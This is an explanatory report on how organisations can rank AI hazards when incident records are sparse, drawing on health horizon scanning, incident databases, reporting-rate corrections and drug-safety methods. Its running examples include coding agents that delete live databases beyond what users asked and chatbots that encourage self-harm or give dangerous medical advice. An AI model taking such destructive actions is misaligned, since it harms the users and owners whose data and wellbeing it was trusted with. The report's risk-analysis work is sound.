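# How to rank emerging AI hazards when incident data is sparse and biased

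## The ranking problem and the health methods proposed for it

Hazard ranking is the part of risk management in which an organisation decides which possible harms to deal with first. Companies that build or use AI systems, and the regulators that supervise them, have to rank hazards because far more could go wrong than they have the staff or money to address. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts on 24 AI risks. The experts judged each risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, and five of them more than 10% likely to do so even with pragmatic mitigations in place.

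The usual way to rank hazards is to count past harms, as a motor insurer counts accidents. There are few recorded AI harms to count because the systems are new and change quickly, and the existing records lean towards events that journalists noticed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers its AI incidents from news reports. It acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that these are probably only a subset of what happens. Waiting for a fuller record would mean waiting for more of the harms that the ranking is meant to help prevent, and for the rarest and worst hazards, the first recorded incident might be a catastrophe.

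Health agencies have a similar problem because they must plan for new drugs and devices before much evidence exists. They have worked on it for decades, so their methods are an obvious place to look for help.

### Terms

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), the yearly list of an American patient-safety non-profit, defines a hazard as any fault, design feature or way of using a system that could put people at risk under some circumstances. For example, if a supermarket app has a chatbot that suggests recipes without asking customers about allergies, that design feature is a hazard. A failure mode is a specific way in which the system can go wrong, such as the chatbot telling a customer with a peanut allergy that a satay sauce is safe. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The chatbot's mistake leads to an incident if the customer eats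 the sauce and falls ill, and somebody enters the event in a database. If the customer reads the jar in time, the event is a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not.

Exposure is the amount of use or contact that could lead to a harm, such as the number of recipes the chatbot gives to customers with allergies in a month. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (Perset and Aranda, 2024), describes risk as a function of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. For the supermarket, risk combines the chance of an allergic reaction with how bad the reaction would be. The supermarket's risk register is the list of risks it maintains. The entry for this risk would include a rating, an owner (say, the head of the app team) and a planned measure, such as asking customers about allergies before giving them the first recipe.

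The OECD uses *hazard* and *incident* differently, which matters to anyone who works with its data. Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. They include near misses, so they would count the customer putting the jar back as a hazard. In ECRI's sense, the hazard is the missing question about allergies, whether or not any customer has come close to harm. This report uses ECRI's sense from here on because it allows a source of harm to be ranked before anything has happened. Perset and Aranda also count any event that causes actual harm as an incident, even if nobody records it. This report uses *incident* only for recorded events, to distinguish the harms that occur from the ones that reach a database.

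### Four hazards and three questions

Four hazards serve as running examples: chatbots that give wrong medical advice, coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) that destroy data, fraud with cloned voices, and AI help with a biological weapon. They differ in how much harm they could do and in what anyone can find out about them.

A very large number of people could get wrong medical advice from chatbots, but there is hardly any data on how many are harmed. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an OpenAI analysis that found more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. No central system in healthcare tracks how often wrong AI outputs reach a patient. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety leaders, 9% reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a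 care decision, and 35% were unsure whether they had come across a wrong output.

When a coding agent deletes a database, the owner usually notices quickly and has logs that show what happened. But the owner may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so the public record of these incidents depends on which engineers choose to write about them.

Victims of voice-clone fraud lose money, which gives them a reason to report it to a bank or the police, so some counts of the fraud exist. The counts don't reliably show how many cases involved AI, because a victim who heard a familiar voice on the phone can rarely prove that software produced it.

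There is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate of AI help with biological weapons, and a low count would not be reassuring because a single event could kill so many people. The evidence comes from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement, as in the 2026 survey, where "weapons & cyberattacks" was among the five risks above 10%.

A sensible ranking of these four hazards depends on its purpose. The aim may be to find the largest hazard, the one to act on first, or the one to investigate first, and these can differ. Suppose a company can afford only one safety measure. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

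| Hazard (all figures invented) | Yearly harm, central estimate | Plausible range | Share that the best affordable measure removes | Harm prevented, central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 100 | 60 to 150 | 5% | 5 |
| Data destroyed by a coding agent | 20 | 15 to 30 | 80% | 16 |
| Voice-clone fraud | 50 | 30 to 80 | 10% | 5 |
| AI help with a biological weapon | 40 | 0 to 1,000 | 20% | 8 |

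On the central estimates, wrong medical advice is the largest hazard, but the company's money does the most good against destroyed data. Requiring the agent to ask before it deletes anything removes 80% of the 20 units of harm from destroyed data, and so prevents 16. The biological weapon deserves investigation first, because learning whether its harm exceeds 80 units could change where the money goes. Above that level, the measure against it prevents more than the deletion safeguard does. It would prevent 200 units if the harm were at the top of the range and nothing if it were at the bottom. A study of the harm from wrong medical advice could not change where the money goes, because even at 150 units the measure there prevents only 7.5, while the deletion safeguard prevents at least 12.

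The ranking by size is less certain than it looks in the table. If the company ranked by average harm instead of a central estimate, a modest chance of 1,000 units could put the biological weapon at the top of that list too.

### How health agencies scan the horizon

Health technology assessment is the formal evaluation of a drug, device or procedure to inform decisions on its use and funding. Agencies cannot evaluate everything, and a full evaluation takes time, so many of them use horizon scanning, which is the systematic search for new or emerging developments, followed by filtering and prioritising them. Some writers use the term only for the search and call the whole sequence an early awareness and alert system.

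Sweden's system follows this sequence. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* (Eriksson, Wettermark and colleagues, 2017) describes how a small working group first identifies medicines that it expects to receive marketing authorisation within one to three years. The group meets individual drug companies every year to learn what they are developing. It also reads trial registries, journals, regulators' websites and the output of other countries' scanners, and enters every medicine it finds in a database.

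The group next filters the medicines against eleven criteria and sends those that might matter to outside experts, who write a brief summary of each. To prioritise them, the group meets every quarter, discusses the summaries against the same criteria and draws up a shortlist. Work on an early assessment report for each shortlisted medicine starts once the manufacturer has applied to the European regulator. In the last step, dissemination, the reports go to the county councils, which provide and largely pay for care in their regions, and to a national council that decides which medicines need a managed introduction. *EuroScan*, a description of the field's international network by INAHTA, an association of assessment agencies, adds one more component, the monitoring of technologies after their assessment.

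That network, EuroScan, had 18 member agencies in 2017, most of them in Europe but some as far away as South Korea and New Zealand. They shared findings and wrote a common toolkit of methods. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Research funds the NIHR Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University to do this work. The observatory looks for technologies up to ten years before they become available to the public, according to Newcastle University's *NIHR Innovation Observatory*. Drug companies also go through it to reach the assessment programme of NICE, which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service. It has many users besides NICE. *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, 2026) sorts the British bodies with a say over new medical technology into seven groups and matches them to ten purposes of scanning, from early warning to the search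 for business opportunities.

National agencies can do horizon scanning with very few staff. *Horizon scanning in Brazil* (Gomes, Mata and colleagues, 2019) reports that the national committee's team had three people, with a scanning workload of 0.4 of a full-time post. With some outside help, the team produced 80 documents between January 2014 and July 2018. Several went to government lawyers, because Brazilian patients sue the health ministry for drugs that the country has not yet approved. One report described the weak evidence for metreleptin, a treatment for a rare disease that would have cost over $4 million a year, but the courts still ordered the ministry to pay. Other scans had more effect. When the committee was considering five drugs for psoriasis, its scanners found 13 more in development, some of them apparently more effective, which sharpened the debate over whether to fund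 three of the five.

Horizon scanning is not yet a settled practice in health technology assessment. *Use of Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes by Health Technology Assessment Agencies* (Oortwijn, Jansen and Baltussen, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of agencies in which 27% of respondents had a horizon scanning system, 35% had one to some extent and 38% had none. Nearly three quarters wanted guidance on it. Written accounts of the method also lack detail. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues, 2026) checked 17 of the Innovation Observatory's own reports against a draft checklist. Fewer than half explained how the scanners had selected what to include, and none assessed how certain the evidence was. An AI team that wanted to copy the selection step would often find no written procedure for it.

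### Ranking technologies and ranking hazards

Most health horizon scanning ranks technologies by their expected impact on a health system. Sweden uses eleven criteria, one of which concerns safety. The others include the number of patients, the severity of the disease, the effect on treatment costs, the likely media interest and the chance that hospitals will have to reorganise. INAHTA's criteria have a similar balance: a therapy ranks higher if it treats a disease that has no satisfactory treatment, if it will cost a great deal, or if staff will need retraining. Impact here can be good or bad, so a medicine may reach the top of the list because it will cure many people at great expense.

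A smaller practice, which includes ECRI's yearly list, ranks hazards. The two practices share terms such as "scanning" and "prioritising", so it is easy to credit one with the other's successes. If an agency had correctly predicted which cancer drugs would strain hospital budgets, that would not be evidence that its method could identify the AI failures that will hurt people, because the method was not designed to predict harm.

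AI hazards can also be harder to identify early than new medicines. A new medicine has a name, a manufacturer, a trial registration and an approximate arrival date, and the Swedish group finds it by looking where these facts appear. An AI hazard may have none of these. It can arise after release, when people use a general-purpose system in a way its developer never planned, and no registry lists it in advance.

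Some of the health methods do consider something close to hazards. INAHTA's criteria include whether a technology could spread too fast or people could use it inappropriately, and the Brazilian committee wrote public alerts partly to warn of improper spread. The working routine also transfers without much trouble. An AI company could write its own criteria and keep the fixed schedule, the outside experts, and the known recipient who will act on the result.

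It would still have to decide what its list is meant to show. A place on the Swedish shortlist leads to an assessment report, so that list mainly sets what to investigate first, and INAHTA even counts significant uncertainty about a technology's benefits as a reason to give it priority. ECRI's list is a guide to action. Every hazard on it must be preventable to some degree, and ECRI warns that its choices are not necessarily the most frequent or severe problems, so the hazard ranked first may not be the most dangerous. The 2026 expert survey, which rated probability and severity, comes closest to ranking risks by size.

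Three general tools can also rank technologies or hazards. In Delphi, the method used in the 2026 survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. A risk matrix is a grid that rates each risk by category of likelihood and severity. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods that score options on several criteria and combine the scores with explicit weights.

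## What incident records can and cannot show

Organisations that want to rank AI hazards usually look first at what has already gone wrong. Three public databases collect AI failures from all industries: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's monitor. All three get most of their material from the news.

### Three databases

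Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its editors check each submission before they publish it. They accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 entries in March 2025, each with 1 to 58 news reports attached. By 2026 there were 1,460 entries, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026).

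A small group of people collects most of the records. Of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received by then, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had read an article and passed it on. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the database as of May 2024. The most common sources were American and European news outlets, led by the *Guardian*. Companies add little to the record. The AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of the incidents added since.

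AIAAIC works similarly but also includes controversies. One entry concerns Adobe training an image generator on pictures made with competitors' software, which may not have harmed anyone. In May 2024 the repository had 905 entries, and 47% of them concerned the United States alone. India, with about four times as many people, accounted for 2.3%.

The OECD's monitor collects entries automatically, without human submitters. Software takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (in the OECD's sense of events that could lead to an incident) and unrelated material. This produces much larger numbers. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of the difference comes from duplicates. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident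 can become a second incident. The monitor also includes general stories about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about American chatbot users and self-harm, but only three separate cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general stories.

The choice of database can decide the result. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excludes the OECD's monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader. Its 499 incidents come from the other two databases. Merging databases is also difficult. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common,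 and that an incident's severity was hard to judge from either.

Ranking hazards by number of entries requires a complete record, but an incomplete one is still useful for other purposes. A single incident is enough to show that a failure mode is real, and a well-documented one can show how the harm came about. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, but he could draw on official accident investigations, which hardly any other AI incident has had. A large set of incidents can also correct assumptions about who gets hurt. In most of the 499 cases that Li and colleagues read, the harm fell on people other than the system's user, so a company that considered only its own customers would miss much of it.

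### How harms drop out of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database.

The first is detection, meaning somebody has to notice the harm. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion, so he sees a doctor a week later than he would have. He may never learn that the delay harmed him. Slow harms and harms spread thinly over many people tend to go unnoticed.

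The next step is attribution, which requires someone to recognise that AI played a part. People often miss AI's role in voice-clone fraud. They can also miss it in biased decisions, because a rejected job applicant rarely finds out that software made the decision.

A record then has to exist and survive. Coding agents leave logs, but a phone call usually leaves only the victim's memory of it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. The lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

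The fourth filter is disclosure. Whoever has the record must be willing to report it. Firms may keep quiet about destroyed data, and governments may withhold records of terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, so even a foiled attempt to build a biological weapon with AI might not become public.

The report then has to make it into the database. An English-language story about an American company is much more likely to be included than a story in a regional Indian newspaper. A viral chatbot answer or a fatal self-driving crash will almost certainly be included.

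Finally, the event has to be within the database's scope. The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be sudden. As Li and colleagues point out, harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, involve no such event, so they are unlikely to appear.

Losses compound across the six filters. To use invented figures, if each case of a harm had a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases would reach the database, compared with fewer than 2% if the chance were 50%. Two hazards that caused the same number of harms could therefore differ more than thirtyfold in their number of entries.

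### From reports to rates

The number of reports that a database can expect for a hazard is the product of three things:

**expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, such as a session with a coding agent. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm ends up in the database, and it combines all six filters. Someone who ranks hazards by counting reports assumes that exposure and reporting probability are the same for every hazard.

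The invented figures below show how far wrong that can go.

| All figures invented | Data destroyed by a coding agent | Wrong medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the database | 60 | 12 |
| Reporting probability | 30% | 1% |
| Harms that occurred | 200 | 1,200 |
| Exposure | 100 million sessions | 20 million conversations |
| Harm rate | 2 per million | 60 per million |

Destroyed data is reported five times as often as harmful medical advice. Dividing each count by the probability that a case is reported reverses the order, giving an estimated 1,200 cases of harmful medical advice and 200 of destroyed data. Dividing again by exposure widens the relative gap, with 60 cases per million for harmful medical advice and 2 per million for destroyed data.

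Correcting for exposure alone would have produced a tie, because both hazards have 0.6 reports per million uses. The whole thirtyfold difference in the harm rate comes from the two reporting probabilities, which usually nobody has measured. If the database captured 6% of the medical harms instead of 1%, there would have been 200 of them, the same as for destroyed data. The order by total harm therefore depends on whether the true figure is above or below 6%, and an organisation that doesn't know which cannot establish that order, however carefully it counts reports.

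The total, combined with severity, measures how large a hazard is, while the rate measures how dangerous each use is. The rates in the table are hard to compare directly because a session in which an agent rewrites a program is a different unit from a conversation about a rash.

Surveys can sometimes help estimate the probability that an incident is reported. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That implies about 20 victims for every complaint, although the surveys used date from 2005 to 2017.

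This is hard to apply to AI fraud because it is unclear which cases involved AI. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. Multiplying those by 20 gives 88,000 victims. But about 62,000 of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and multiplying those by 20 gives 1.24 million. The second estimate is 14 times the first, and better data on how many victims complain would not change that ratio. Where there is no survey, an organisation has to start with an expert's estimate and correct it as incidents come in.

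### When there are no reports

A new or rare hazard may have no recorded incidents. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

The rule of three estimates how high the probability of harm could be before seeing no harm would be surprising. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

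That assumes every harm gets reported. If only a tenth are, the chance that a use leads to a report is *p*/10, and the upper bound on *p* rises to 30/*n*. Suppose a new coding agent has run for a million sessions with no reports (again an invented figure). If every harm is reported, its harm rate is probably below 3 per million. If one harm in ten is reported, the rate could be as high as 30 per million, which is fifteen times the rate for destroyed data in the table above. Thirty customers could have lost data without any appearing in the record, so the agent should not be ranked last only because its count is zero.

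The rule also depends on choosing the right *n*. Nobody has used a chatbot to carry out a biological attack that killed millions. To estimate the risk of such an attack, *n* should count attempts by people who want to cause mass death and have some means of doing so, not the billions of conversations people have had with chatbots, since almost none of those people were attempting an attack. If there had been 30 such attempts (an invented figure), the upper bound would be about 10% per attempt, which is high for an event that could kill millions. Even that bound would apply only to the models used in those attempts, because the rule requires the probability to stay the same from one trial to the next, and each new model could be better at helping attackers.

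### Estimating trends from partial data

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework meant to extract some information from data this poor. It compares the same hazard in two periods, rather than different hazards with each other, and separates growth in harm from growth in use.

An analyst begins by writing a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst must therefore decide at the start whether, for example, to count attempted suicides or only deaths by suicide.

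The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user numbers, and can use incident databases to set a minimum for the harm. In Tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree, the analyst must abstain, which is Tier 4. The analyst gives the final answer the same confidence as its weakest part.

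The two trends then put the hazard on one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: safeguards seem to work, keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

If the analyst cannot determine one of the trends, the hazard is unclassifiable.

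The main worked case concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares 2024 with 2025 by the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it.

No source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated their number from proxies. They used ChatGPT's weekly users, the US share of those users (about 18%) and OpenAI's share of traffic to chatbot sites to estimate that weekly American chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to all chatbots and estimated an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

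The harm estimate is based on OpenAI's comparison of how its models respond in difficult conversations of this kind. It assumes that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, and the trajectory is classified as Mitigating.

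A simulation allowed for errors in either direction of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate. Of the random draws within those limits, 58.6% were classified as Mitigating, 31.6% as Unclassifiable and 9.8% as Escalating.

With those inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws (Mitigating) and rises in about 14% (Escalating). The method divides the difference, 68%, between the two trajectories in proportion to their draws and labels the rest Unclassifiable. Mitigating's share is 58.6%. This is a cautious convention, and the output is better read as a score than as a probability.

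The public databases would have shown something very different. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. One of the twelve covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another covered an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. Because of those two entries, the estimated number of harms in the AIID rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

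Several assumptions in the estimate are weak. It applies the 0.15% figure that OpenAI published in October 2025 to every chatbot in both years. The percentages of undesirable responses come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so they may be too high for ordinary ones. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases, and these apps may behave much worse than ChatGPT.

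A more basic problem is that the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesirable responses. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Yet the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, as if they were separate measurements. The finding may well be right, since newer models probably handle these conversations better, but the percentages add little to what OpenAI had already published.

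The label can also mislead. The trajectory was classed as Mitigating even though, on these estimates, there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their categories do not measure the absolute scale of a harm and that users should read them alongside the estimates. Someone ranking hazards by size would need the estimate of 4 million.

The method works better where the law requires reporting. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Recorded crashes almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gave 91% for Mitigating.

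Cyberattacks on large financial firms could not be classified. The aim was to estimate how many of the firms that suffer AI-enabled attacks have their data breached as a result. The best source was a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon. Its count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while its count for the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflected a change in who contributed data to Verizon, and the size of the firm was unknown for most of the breaches. No source separated attacks that used AI from the rest. Exposure was even harder to measure, because it should include every failed and undetected attack, and attackers do not publish their attempts.

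The same difficulty affects investment scams that use deepfakes, including cloned voices. These scams were also unclassifiable. The difficulty would be worse for biological weapons. When people cause harm on purpose, the number of times a system is used is a poor guide to the number of attempts. The framework therefore works best for accidents in widely used products. Of the four hazards in this report, it could probably help assess medical advice and, if the companies shared their logs, destroyed data.

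Trends have one advantage over counts. If the reporting probability is unknown but constant, it cancels out when the analyst divides one year's reports by the previous year's. But this probability often changes. After the first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, journalists had a reason to look for more cases, and victims' families had a reason to suspect a chatbot.

### What drug-safety monitoring adds

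Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, they rely heavily on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects, and most side effects go unreported. A doctor may mistake a drug reaction for a symptom of the disease, or be too busy to fill in the form. Faults in medical devices also go unreported, because a nurse who replaces a faulty pump may not think to report it. Regulators also often lack good figures on how many people used a product and for how long.

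Disproportionality analysis compares the share of reports that concern one harm across different products. Suppose regulators collected reports about chatbots, and 20 of the 200 reports about chatbot A concerned wrong drug doses, compared with 20 of the 1,000 reports about all other chatbots. Wrong doses would make up 10% of the reports for A and 2% for the others, a ratio of 5, which would be a reason to look at how A handles questions about doses.

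The method works without exposure figures. If A had twice as many users and therefore twice as many reports of every kind, the share would still be 10%. A general reluctance to report problems with A would also leave it unchanged, provided the reluctance affected all kinds of problem equally.

That strength also means the method cannot detect a product that is worse in every respect. If A became twice as likely to cause each kind of harm, the share of each kind in its reports would not change. Publicity can also create a false signal. If a newspaper story about A and drug doses led 30 more users to report old cases, the share would rise to 50 in 230 and the ratio to about 11, though the chatbot was no more dangerous than before. A surge of reports about another problem with A would lower the share of dose errors and could hide a real signal.

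For these reasons, drug regulators treat a high ratio as a prompt to investigate, not as a measure of risk. An AI company could use the ratio to decide which product to examine for a known type of failure, but not to judge whether wrong medical advice is a bigger hazard than destroyed data, because the ratio compares products and does not estimate how often either harm occurs. The company would also need far more reports per product than the AIID has, from a source less affected by a product's fame than the news is.

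### Reporting in hospitals

ECRI's survey of 124 people shows how much detection and attribution matter, even among professionals. In the survey, 35% were unsure whether they had come across a wrong AI output, and they could hardly have reported an error they did not know they had seen. Another 31% had come across an output in the previous year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. About 11 people (9%) reported an error that reached a patient or affected care.

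These figures do not directly measure rates. A respondent who saw one bad output in a year counts the same as one who saw a hundred, and the survey did not measure how many outputs each respondent had seen. The tools also varied. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The errors these tools make may have little in common with those of a chatbot that patients consult at home.

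ECRI has responded by accepting reports of AI errors, malfunctions and near misses through its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI also uses the reports to compile its yearly list of hazards. The first AI reports had arrived by November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also has a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. That method could eventually supply some of the missing rates.

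An investigated report is much more useful than a news story because someone has checked whether the AI was at fault. But the network still depends on people choosing to report. An ECRI affiliate has collected more than 8 million safety event reports from American healthcare providers, yet ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the year's ten patient safety concerns. One cause is staff fear of blame, according to 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases*. The network also covers only care settings, so the man with chest pain who asked a chatbot at home would probably not appear in it.

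### Reporting duties in late 2026

Few laws require anyone to report AI incidents, and the broadest one does not yet apply. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

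Even then, the reports will go to different places. The EU's AI Office will receive reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. National authorities will receive most of the others and must notify the Commission of each serious incident immediately, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish the reports, and they think the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

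Two narrower duties already apply. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a few leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in 2027. Neither state requires the reports to be public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty, apart from sector-specific rules such as the American one on crashes.

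The state laws could lead to a report if AI helped someone with a biological weapon, but a typical case of wrong medical advice, voice-clone fraud or a deleted company database would be too small for the laws to cover. For those hazards, most of the useful information will stay with the companies and their insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers pool their claims data with public records in a shared database. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous channel for voluntary reports, run by the US standards agency NIST and modelled on NASA's for aviation.

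## Listing the hazards and choosing the criteria

A ranking can only include hazards that are on the list. The incident record leaves out a lot, so an organisation also needs other sources of candidate hazards, and then a way to narrow them down to a number that people can compare.

### Gathering candidates

ECRI's engineers, scientists and clinicians start by nominating hazards they have come across while investigating incidents, testing devices, observing hospitals, reading the literature or talking to clinicians and suppliers. They also consider the thousands of problem reports ECRI receives. An AI company has people in similar positions. Its support staff read complaints, its security team investigates misuse, and its engineers know which checks they skipped to meet a deadline.

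Laboratory tests can reveal a hazard before anyone has reported harm. ECRI asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place a return electrode, the pad that carries current from an electrosurgical tool back out of the patient's body, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot said yes, but ECRI warns that this placement risks burning the patient. One such answer is enough to justify listing the hazard, but it doesn't show how often chatbots make the mistake or how often anyone follows the advice.

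Near misses are another source, and software can log some of them automatically. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for AI agents under attack, with a separate level for harmful actions that a control blocked before they had any effect. A company that logged these could learn, without losing a database, that its coding agent sometimes tries to delete live ones.

Structured techniques help analysts find hazards that nobody has encountered yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes hazard and operability studies, in which analysts state what a system should do and use a fixed set of guidewords to think of ways it could deviate. Suppose a coding agent is meant to delete the temporary files its user named. Using the guideword "more", analysts might consider whether it could delete other files as well. "Other than" might lead them to consider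 whether it could delete files from the live system instead of the test copy, and "early" whether it could start before the backup has finished. Analysts can also use a fishbone diagram to work backward from an event, such as a lost database, to its possible causes.

Published taxonomies are most useful for finding gaps in a company's list of hazards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reviews several of them. A widely used one from Google DeepMind has six groups, including misinformation and malicious use. Another, by Yampolskiy, sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. A company with no candidates in one of these groups should ask why. Before adding an entry to its own list, the company has to rewrite it as a fault, design feature or way of using a system, because writers on AI often use "hazard",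 "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out.

The next step is to filter the candidates. ECRI leaves out problems that concern only one model or supplier. An AI company might also drop duplicates, hazards outside its control, and hazards for which nobody can describe a path to harm. It should record what it dropped and why. Health agencies often do this poorly. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues found a search strategy in only 38% of the English horizon scanning reports they checked. Their proposed checklist would require scanners to list every source, the date they last searched it and any AI tool they used.

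### Splitting and merging entries

Any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) argues that defining those categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. The table below shows how splitting wrong medical advice into three entries, or merging voice-clone fraud with two other kinds of AI-assisted fraud, changes a ranking based on the invented yearly harms in the first section.

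| Place (all figures invented) | Original list | Medical advice split | Fraud merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong medical advice, 100 | Voice-clone fraud, 50 | AI-assisted fraud, 130 |
| 2 | Voice-clone fraud, 50 | Missed emergencies, 45 | Wrong medical advice, 100 |
| 3 | Biological weapon, 40 | Biological weapon, 40 | Biological weapon, 40 |
| 4 | Destroyed data, 20 | Wrong drug doses, 30 | Destroyed data, 20 |
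| 5 | | Bad advice on long-term illness, 25 | |
| 6 | | Destroyed data, 20 | |

Chatbots cause the same 100 units of harm in all three columns, but wrong medical advice loses first place when the list-maker splits it or merges other entries. A team could therefore keep its own product out of the top places by asking for its hazards to be listed in more detail. Splitting can also lower a hazard's rank in a vote, because people who worry about medical advice may divide their votes among three entries.

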